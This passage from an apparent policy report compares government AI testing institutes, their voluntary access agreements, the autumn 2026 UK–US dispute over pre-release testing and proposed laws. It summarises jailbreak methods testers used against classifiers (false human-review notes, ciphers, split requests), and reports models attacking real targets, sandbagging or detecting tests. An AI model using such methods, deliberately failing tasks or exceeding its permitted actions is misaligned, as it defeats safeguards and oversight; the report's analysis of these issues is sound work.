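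The network does much less to help its members get access to unreleased models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that this should not change. She recommends that the British and American bodies freely share standards, software and lessons about running an institute, and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, or results once a model is public. She says that by default they should not give the whole network access to a model or its test results before release, though they might share these with a trusted ally. She worries mainly that a leak would help rival governments or criminals, and that developers who can refuse access would stop cooperating.

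That is a reasonable concern, and small institutes would probably accept stricter security in exchange for access. But they would still depend on what Britain and the United States choose to tell them. That position is fragile, since even the UK institute lost access for a time in September 2026. Thurnherr also acknowledges that sharing too much has a drawback, since institutes with the same tools and research plans can all make the same mistake. Small institutes are useful partly because they may notice something the large ones overlooked.

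Joint testing has so far given the four institutes a part in frontier evaluation, but mostly in designing tests and checking released models. They can't use it to warn their governments about a dangerous model before launch. To do that, they would need their own agreements with developers, and staff who could begin work within days.

France, India and Australia have set up similar bodies. France's institute, INESIA, pools the work of existing public organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency. It advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test could change, and to start with something quick. India's institute links universities and research bodies. India hosted a network meeting in February 2026, although it isn't listed as a member. Australia took part in the joint tests before it had an institute of its own. None of these three institutes can compel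 a developer to provide a model either.

| Country | Origin | Where it sits | Known money or staff | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Prime minister's instruction, 2023 | IPA, with 12 ministries and agencies | ¥8.8 billion in one supplementary budget; about 30 staff | Helped lead joint tests |
| South Korea | Government decision, 2024; statute in force 2026 | Government-funded laboratory | About 30 staff planned | Joint tests |
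| Canada | Federal budget, 2024 | Innovation department, with research partners | C$50 million over five years | Joint tests; funds research |
| Singapore | Government designation, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the original centre | Helped lead joint tests |
| France | Government decision, 2025 | Network of public bodies under the prime minister's security secretariat | – | Joint tests |
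| India | Government AI programme, 2025 | Universities and research bodies | – | Not a network member |
| Australia | Government decision, 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million | Joint tests, before the institute existed |

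## The terms on which developers let governments test their models

Like the smaller institutes, the British and American testing bodies can't order a developer to hand over a model. They depend on access agreements, usually voluntary arrangements under which developers let governments test their models. The known agreements promise cooperation in general terms. None of the published texts or summaries specifies how many days testers get or who decides what they may publish about a model.

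### Memoranda, research agreements and public promises

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together. It can be a binding contract, but the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include the words "voluntary, not legally binding", so the government could not sue a company that stopped sharing its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasts the American memoranda of 2024, which carry no penalties for a breach, with California's proposed AI safety law, which would have penalized companies that broke it.

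Developers can easily leave their agreements with the British government. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date or notice period. Google's lasts 36 months, but either side could stop cooperating sooner because nothing in it is binding. All three allow for separate binding agreements, so a developer could sign a contract that requires the testers to keep information secret without requiring the developer to share any.

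US law lets federal laboratories sign a firmer kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, and the two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions and how to protect trade secrets. A CRADA is a contract, so a company can sue if the government leaks its secrets. But either side can usually leave with written notice, so a CRADA wouldn't guarantee access to a developer's next model. NIST says the US center has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit, but described the center's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda.

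The loosest arrangement is a public promise, which a company can drop whenever it is willing to accept the embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for breaking promises to consumers, but a promise to let a government test a model isn't obviously one of those. By August 2024, 16 companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the two companies' memoranda with the institute went further because they let the government review models.

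### What access can include

An agreement to share a model before release leaves many terms open, including how early testers get access. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026. That was long enough to run the model repeatedly on a simulated network the institute had already built, but far too short for an uplift study with human participants. Late access also leaves the developer little time to fix problems. If testers report a serious flaw the day before a launch, the developer has to delay the product or release it with a known weakness.

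Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so testers may examine an earlier version than the one customers will use. Later training can add abilities or make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can't tell whether their results still apply to the final version unless the developer explains what it changed or lets them repeat the most important tests.

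Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to see what it can do, and the protected version to judge how hard it would be for a member of the public to misuse the product. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that developers "frequently" gave the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The word "frequently" suggests they sometimes didn't.

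Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but developers don't always let outsiders see all of it. Without it, testers may miss that a model recognised a test or failed a task deliberately. When the UK institute investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets, staff learned from the model's reasoning that it had often persuaded itself the targets were simulated, which the attacks alone would not have revealed. Even the full reasoning may leave out some of what affects a model's behaviour.

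Testers with a model's weights can run it on their own computers, examine its internal calculations, and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They can also keep classified test questions from the developer. Without the weights, they usually have to send their questions to the company's servers, where its staff might be able to read them. The US center's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, but NIST didn't mention weights in its announcement.

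Developers have a strong reason not to share model weights, since anyone who steals them has the model. Thurnherr counts weights among the most sensitive information an institute can hold. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that several US officials have publicly questioned whether the government should get unreleased models at all, because foreign spies might target them.

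Some models are never released to the public. A company may use one internally for months to write code or do research, and in that time it could damage the company's systems or leak its secrets. Testers who see only models that are about to launch will miss these risks. The American agreements of 2024 provided for access to "major new models" before and after their public release, so a developer could argue that they didn't cover a model it never planned to release. By May 2026 the US center had tested some unreleased models, which may have been awaiting launch or kept for the companies' own use.

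Whoever controls publication determines what everyone else learns from the tests. Outsiders will hear mostly about problems that companies have already fixed if developers can veto a report. When the government decides what to publish, officials can withhold reports, as the Trump administration did in June 2026.

### What the known agreements promise

Britain has published its memoranda, but they contain little about testing. The day before the UK institute was renamed, the science department (DSIT) and Anthropic signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in which they agreed to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The wording is weaker still in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), where cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing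 technical information with the institute.

Google DeepMind made the most specific promise. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". "Priority" could mean access before the public, access before other governments, or just quick help from Google's engineers.

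Each memorandum is mostly about using AI rather than testing it. Google, for example, agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI discussed taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. Google's memorandum rules out any advantage or disadvantage in competitions for public contracts. Even so, a department that wants a company's products and investment has a reason to avoid a public dispute over access to one model.

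More detailed terms may exist in documents that the government hasn't published. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI refer to existing partnerships with the UK AI Security Institute, and the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of earlier collaboration, including testing.

It also announces a separate research memorandum with Google that provides for shared data and joint publications. One of the first subjects is how to monitor models' written reasoning. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google's account of the same agreement, describes the partnership's focus as foundational research. Such work could improve testing everywhere, but it doesn't entitle the institute to see any particular model.

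The American agreements are clearly meant for testing, but their texts are not public; the reverse is true of the British ones. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for access to major new models. The American institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

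By May 2026 the center had renegotiated both agreements to fit Howard Lutnick's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department has not published the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements still include the plan to work with Britain. That question became important in September, when the White House asked the same two companies to withhold new models from British testers.

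The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. They cover evaluations before and after release, and staff from other agencies can take part. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, although NIST didn't list the models. Within a week the announcement page had disappeared, and with it the public's only official description of the terms. The link later led to the center's general website. The Next Web points out that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the government had cancelled the programme, and testing continued.

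| Agreement | Published terms on testing | Duration | Public text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | None given | Yes |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None given | Yes |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months | Yes |
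| UK institute and Google DeepMind, research memorandum, December 2025 | Shared data, joint publications | None given | Announcements only |
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, later revised | Access to major new models before and after release | None given | Announcement only |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, including in classified settings | None given | Announcement only, since removed |

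The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026 gave American developers a second way to let the government test their models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the framework, and that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not reveal which companies were taking part. A company could now have one agreement with the US center and another arrangement under the framework, and outsiders can't tell which takes precedence if the two conflict.

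### How early access changed Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 redesign of its safeguards is a good example of what testers can do with deep access. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with dangerous work, particularly on biological weapons. Before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it let British and American government testers attack several prototypes of these classifiers. It gave them models with different levels of protection, from none to full, and internal documents about how the safeguards worked.

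The testers could also see the scores that the classifiers gave their messages. An ordinary user learns only that the system blocked a request. With the scores, a tester can tell which failed attempts came closest to getting through and build on those.

The testers fooled early classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the exchange. They disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into pieces that looked harmless separately. They also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a similar attack would probably have worked if it had blocked only that one method.

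This account comes from Anthropic, which didn't date every repair, so some may have come between one model's launch and the next. NIST (2025) confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the American and British work. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the UK institute itself highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided.

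Early access doesn't always lead to a fix before launch. The US center used early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to learn how it worked, but found its two flaws only after the release.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. It had not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had given comparable American organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

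Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, with more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. British testers could therefore look for ways around Fable 5.1's safeguards once it was public, but those safeguards would have made it hard to measure how well the underlying model could hack. Any weakness they found would also have been in a product the public was already using.

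The British government's response was mild. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as stressing that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. At that point, Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 could have been an isolated case.

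On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request became public just after Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations.

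A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The policy can't have banned all early British testing, because the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. Perhaps the rule was that American testers went first. British officials might not have noticed such a rule if the American review finished well before the launch.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim when a model can find flaws in widely used software, since each additional group with access makes a leak a little more likely. But the delay also had a drawback for the United States, because British testers might have found flaws that the Americans missed in models that many Americans would use. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a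 "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US center.

Neither company seems to have broken its published memorandum. Anthropic had promised to continue its research with the institute, and OpenAI had only listed things the two sides might do. A binding contract could have changed the outcome, because the White House had made a request, not a legal order, and a company with a contractual duty would have had a good reason to refuse. But after the export controls in June, a developer would probably have insisted on a clause that released it whenever the US government objected.

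The dispute was short. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. A month later OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Nothing in the published British memoranda would prevent a similar dispute.

### Whether voluntary access is good enough

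The best argument for voluntary access is how much developers have been willing to share. Anthropic gave government testers unfinished safeguards and internal documents in 2025. OpenAI gave the UK institute similar help, including the written reasoning of the AI system that monitored its products for biological misuse. A law could require developers to hand over this kind of material, and the EU's procedural rules come close to doing so. But the companies' engineers also spent months discussing the systems with the testers, and it would be hard to legally compel them to give helpful explanations.

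Voluntary agreements are also quick to make and change. The American institute announced its first two about ten months after the government announced the institute. When a new administration gave the center different instructions, the center could renegotiate its agreements without waiting for Congress.

Supporters also argue that developers trust testers who can't punish them. If that trust were fragile, we might expect a company to withdraw after an embarrassing report. The UK institute published its account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned attacks in August 2026, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later. American policy is a better explanation for this than retaliation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners, and the White House made the same request of OpenAI. Anthropic also published its own review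 of four incidents in September, which would have been odd if it wanted to avoid the subject.

The main argument against voluntary access is that the company under test can set the terms. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by arguing that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would address a developer's reluctance, but it would work less well against pressure from the US government, because an American company might then have to choose which government to disobey.

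Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects this pressure to continue, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The White House's reversal a month later suggests he was too pessimistic, though one reversal doesn't show what officials will do when a more dangerous model appears.

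A developer's own influence is harder to observe because much of it comes from what the company doesn't offer. Thurnherr warns that a company may withhold information if no law requires it to share, particularly when an institute doesn't know what to ask for. The UK institute would notice that it had not received Mythos 5.1, but it might never learn about an internal test with worrying results or a stronger version of a model it had already examined. Developers can also decline to sign an agreement. Meta was not among the five American developers with which the US center had announced agreements by May 2026.

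Governments could address some of these problems without making access compulsory. They could ask developers to agree to a minimum number of days for testing, a final check of the version that will be released, and a public summary of the results, and they could announce when a developer refuses. NIST praised its 2026 agreements for their flexibility to respond to advances in AI. Flexibility is useful for deciding which dangers to test, since new ones keep appearing. It is much less useful for the number of days or the right to publish, because leaving those terms open will usually favour the developer, which can refuse.

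## British and American proposals to put the mandate into law

In 2026, British and American politicians proposed putting some of these arrangements into law. The British government wanted the power to inspect and test AI that essential services depend on. Three draft laws would establish the US center by statute, but all three would rely on developers to share their models voluntarily.

### The clause in Britain's cyber bill

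The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill aims to protect essential services, such as health care, energy and drinking water, from cyberattacks. The government turned to AI late in the Bill's passage. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in early September ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled its clause a week later.

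According to Smith, the clause could make an AI developer a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model, even if the developer had no office in Britain. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to test its own models, and ministers could impose sanctions if it refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and write the detailed rules later, as secondary legislation. Parliament can reject such rules but normally can't amend them.

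Both accounts could be accurate. Officials can't investigate an incident properly without some power to inspect the developer, but a broadly worded power might also let them test a model before anything had gone wrong. The later rules would have to specify whether they could.

The clause would remove any doubt about whether the British government has a legal power over foreign developers, but it deliberately leaves the details to ministers. It also creates uncertainty about who counts as a supplier, especially for open-weight models, because a developer may not know that a British water company has downloaded its model.

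It is less clear whether the power would cover unreleased models. If it depends on an essential service using the model, a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a model with no customers yet. The government might reply that a company whose older model already runs in hospitals is a critical supplier, so officials can inspect all its work. Because of this uncertainty, the clause might not have helped the UK institute in September 2026, when developers were withholding new models.

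An amendment by Labour MP Alex Sobel was narrower. It would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, during an emergency. The clause itself defines "AI system", so companies could check whether their products were covered. Ministers would still need to make regulations before using the power.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had promised that the government would work out any measures with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The clause came a week later, which left little time to do so. The Bill was already at its last stage for substantial amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. Consultation could still improve the later rules, but by then MPs could no longer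 narrow the power itself.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, found in a report published on 18 November that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers over model access. The committee said that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible but did not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents.

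The government's account of the autumn supports this finding. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with developers and the US government "to retain access" for the institute, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The effort succeeded, and the institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. An inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't normally have to negotiate this much to keep it.

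Another Commons committee had already found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and it wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' later finding that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had withheld. Perhaps the earlier refusals involved less important models, or the companies eventually gave way. Outsiders can't tell, because the government doesn't publish refusals.

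The committee identifies several other gaps. Developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, have independent experts verify their safety claims, or report incidents. Nobody has the power to halt a release, and there are too few limits on how companies train and use models internally. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers, better ways for people to get compensation, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

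The first gap on the list is the lack of agreed definitions of harm and acceptable risk. It probably needs filling before the others, because the use of a power to stop releases is unpredictable until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic ran into this problem with the US export controls of June 2026.

The committee's approach combines definite powers with adaptable rules. It proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would have to be fairly general to cover unforeseen harms. It also expects regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes.

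British law has limited power over developers based abroad. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Smith emphasises that the October clause would apply to companies anywhere. Parliament can write such a law, but a foreign company with no British staff or assets could ignore a fine. The government's strongest threat would then be to bar British hospitals and power stations from using the model, which would also deprive them of a useful tool.

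The government normally has two months to respond to a committee report, so its reply is due in January 2027. Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but that didn't commit him to giving the institute a right of access.

### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The committee's findings support giving any new powers to a separate regulator instead of the UK institute. It wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and ability to attract talent that it credits for the institute's success. It also wants the government, accountable to Parliament and advised by researchers, to decide which risks society should accept. The institute would therefore measure what a model can do without deciding whether that is too dangerous.

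Separating approval from testing has other advantages. If one body did both, its testers might hesitate to report a serious flaw in a model that their colleagues had just cleared. A separate regulator could also inspect the institute, whose test agents attacked real targets in July 2026. British aviation is divided in roughly this way between the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which finds out why aircraft crash and doesn't assign blame.

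The difficulty is deciding what the institute may tell the regulator. If the institute has to pass on everything it learns, developers will treat its staff as the regulator's inspectors and share less. If it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to repeat the tests with fewer experts. As a compromise, the institute could report only dangers above an agreed level. Alternatively, the law could give the regulator its own right of access and let it hire the institute for particular tests, so that developers knew which tests could lead to penalties.

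A second body would also need staff, and it would compete with the institute for the same small pool of specialists. Britain could easily end up with a weaker institute and a regulator like the EU's AI Office, which has strong powers but few testers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators address some of AI's harms but that no single body coordinates them. A frontier AI regulator could coordinate them, or it could become one more agency that companies and the public have to learn to deal with.

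According to the Tony Blair Institute, an earlier government reportedly intended to make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn what was then the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Such a body has its own leadership, and ministers don't direct its daily work, so the change would have protected the institute from a letter like the one Peter Kyle used to change its remit in 2025. But if the institute had enforced the commitments itself, it would in effect have been a regulator.

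### Three American texts

In the United States, the main proposals would establish the existing center in law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would mostly write the center's current work into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would go furthest by having the center license private organisations to audit developers. In the Senate, Young and Cantwell's bipartisan *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) proposes a center that mainly helps companies and agencies develop voluntary testing practices.

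| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Test American and adversaries' models, manage voluntary agreements, support standards | 27 duties, including testing models and licensing auditors | 17 functions, mostly guidance and test methods |
| Compulsory powers | None | License auditors, charge fees, receive mandatory incident reports | No new enforcement powers |
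| Funding | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | $100 million a year, 2027–29, plus fees | No amount in the section on the center |
| Models covered | The center would publish a definition within 180 days | Rules for developers apply above 10^26 training operations | No threshold |
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST |
| End date | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None in the section on the center |

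The funding figures are authorisations, which permit spending but don't provide it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

All three texts would require the center to exist, at least until any end date, so a commerce secretary could no longer close it alone. The Great American draft would also make clear that the center's mandate covers loss of control, which Lutnick's task list left in doubt. It lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a possible cause of catastrophic risk, alongside weapons assistance and cyberattacks. The draft defines a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

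Two of the texts explicitly limit the center's authority. The AI Security and Innovation Act gives it no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and Young and Cantwell's bill gives it no new enforcement authority. Under either bill, developers would clearly be free to refuse a test.

The AI Security and Innovation Act deliberately leaves the center's remit open. The director could evaluate "any relevant" AI system and take any other action needed to carry out the center's broad activities. The center could therefore start testing for a new kind of danger without asking Congress. Vagueness is sensible here because it lets the center choose new things to test without giving it power over anyone.

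The Senate bill could make the center's main job less clear. Lutnick's list expressly includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of their models. Young and Cantwell's bill would have the center assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". This probably covers a model that a developer lends for testing, but the bill doesn't mention testing before release. It also includes a list of occupations people should train for, which has little to do with frontier evaluation.

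The Great American draft includes the same item in an unranked list of 27 duties. The list would score high on Chun and Rainey's measure of priority ambiguity, since a director with limited staff could justify working on almost any duty first.

### Incident reports and auditors

The Great American draft would place binding obligations on developers, though most of them concern documents and audits. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to report critical safety incidents to the center within 15 days, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million each per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in would enforce the rules, so the center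 wouldn't impose penalties.

The definition of a critical safety incident includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", however minor. The narrow jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would arguably count, but so would the minor jailbreaks that hobbyists routinely find. Companies might overwhelm the center with trivial reports, or decide for themselves which incidents mattered and risk a fine.

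The auditors would face a similar difficulty in judging whether a developer's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Reasonable auditors could disagree completely, because they would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Transformer notes that developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

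The section on the center also contains a simple drafting error. It defines "foreign adversary" but directs the center to evaluate systems from a "foreign competitor", which it doesn't define. China would qualify under either term, but France, the home of Mistral, is only a competitor.

### Developers' trust and the limits on using test results

The most common objection to a stronger tester is that developers would stop sharing information with it. The American texts address this objection with strict confidentiality rules. Under both House texts, the center couldn't publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Young and Cantwell would let each company decide which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the center could see that material.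 The center could give other agencies only combined data that didn't identify the source.

These promises would probably encourage developers to share more, but they could also prevent anyone from acting on a serious finding. Suppose a company lent the center an unreleased model and the testers found that it could attack power grids. Commerce officials might want to require an export licence. The company could argue that the law barred them from using the finding because it came from information the company had provided. Officials could answer that the test results belonged to the center. Neither House text settles who would be right, and the answer could also determine whether the center may publish a critical evaluation without the developer's permission.

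The rule probably wouldn't have blocked the June export controls, since the report that prompted them came from Amazon and the rule protects only the company that supplies the information. But it would reward a company for being first to show the government its own dangerous model.

The Great American draft would require the center to refer to the attorney general any problems that auditors find, which also conflicts with its confidentiality rule, since that rule could cover the auditors' reports. Congress could fix this by stating which findings officials may use, such as evidence of an imminent danger to life.

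The Senate bill's confidentiality rule could also stop the center from sharing a developer's material with the UK institute, which might make joint tests difficult. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the center share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries it classes as adversaries. This provision wouldn't have prevented the dispute in September 2026, because the White House went directly to the developers.

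Smith also worries that developers may delay products in Britain if its rules are stricter than other countries'. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and may explain part of the EU's figure too. The numbers don't show how much delay a right to test models would add.

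### Definitions that go out of date

A statute is harder to update than a minister's letter, so a bad definition could last for years. The Great American draft's threshold of 10^26 operations is clear and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But like the EU's threshold, it could miss small models that are unusually capable, and unlike the EU's rules, the draft's definition provides no way to designate such a model individually.

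The AI Security and Innovation Act deals with this better. The center would write the definition of a covered system with intelligence and cybersecurity officials, publish it, and update it when necessary. Outsiders could read and criticise it, unlike the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order. Congress would also expressly delegate the definition to the center, which *Loper Bright* still allows. However, the definition could take up to 180 days, longer than the five months Anthropic took to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The center could use its authority to test "any relevant" system in the meantime.

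All three texts use "AI" instead of "super intelligence", the term the president adopted later. His order doesn't cover statutes, so enacting any of the three would rename the center again. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the act's table of contents has "Standards" in place of "Security".

### Political control of a stronger center

Critics of a stronger center can point to the administration's interference in its work in 2026. A politically controlled center could use the power to license and suspend auditors to pressure a company the president disliked. Supporters can reply that the center's weakness didn't protect it from interference.

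But the bills would offer only limited protection. The commerce secretary would appoint the director under both House texts, and none of the three bills gives the head of the center a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires a director with relevant experience, but Collin Burns had that experience when the White House removed him. The act also provides that the director "may" publish evaluations, so an administration could halt them again without breaking the law.

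The two House texts do more to get the center's views heard. The director would have to be part of any White House interagency process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Even these provisions might not have changed much in June, because the Commerce Department imposed the export controls without an interagency review for the director to join.

Congress would at least receive an annual report on the center's budget and goals, which would make neglect easier to spot. The end dates would prompt legislators to review the law, but the center would lose its statutory basis if they did nothing. The Great American draft sets a three-year term, about as long as the center has existed.

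Some lawmakers think the center should not be in the Commerce Department, because the department's job is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer, they have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the commerce secretary study a move within the department but doesn't require it. Leaving NIST could give the center more senior representation, but it would lose the protection of NIST's procedures for reviewing publications, which the same bill would require it to follow where practicable.

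Pay is less controversial. Both House texts would let the center pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary. The AI Security and Innovation Act limits this to 15 people, while the Great American draft sets no limit.

### What the new Congress could change

None of the three texts has become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

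The AI Security and Innovation Act got furthest in the House. The Science Committee debated and amended it in late June. Members had wanted to authorise closer to $100 million a year, but a procedural rule held them to the $20 million limit set by the House Appropriations Committee. The new majority could raise that limit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

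Obernolte and Trahan hadn't formally introduced their draft by the summer. Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws, so the two tried to pass parts of it separately. A Democratic House could keep the auditing system and drop or narrow the override, but many Republicans and AI companies see a single national rule as the draft's main benefit. The text of the Senate bill records only that it was referred to a committee. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, which should help if she and Young try again.

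President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. He might accept a modest bill such as the AI Security and Innovation Act, which came from a Republican-led committee and leaves testing voluntary. He would be much less likely to sign one that let the government demand access to models, because his executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its frontier model provisions.

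## What the bodies have in common and where they differ

Of the five main government AI bodies, only the AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate, but it has not published a completed evaluation of a frontier model. The British and American bodies have the most results.

| | UK institute | US center | AI Office | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Clearly none | Clearly none | Clear after a model's launch, uncertain before | None | None; the science ministry has some |
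| Remit | Loose, with bias excluded | Written list, unclear on loss of control | Wide, set by statute | Very loose | Statutory list |
| Definitions | Few, with little depending on them | "Super intelligence" unsettled | Exact compute threshold, vaguer "systemic risk" | Broad definition of AI safety | Exact compute threshold plus risk criteria |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Commerce Department decision | EU AI Act | Prime minister's instruction | AI Basic Act |
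| Funding | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About €9 million for outside technical work; total unknown | ¥8.8 billion in one supplementary budget | – |
| Staff | Over 100 technical experts | Under a third of the UK institute's | 125 in late 2025; 36 evaluating models in August 2026 | 31, some part-time | About 30 planned |
| Early access | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary, no known interruption | Mostly negotiated so far | None known | None known |
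| Amount of testing | Over 30 models by April 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Joint tests | Joint tests | Joint tests |
| Timing | Often before release | Before and after release | After release | After release | After release |
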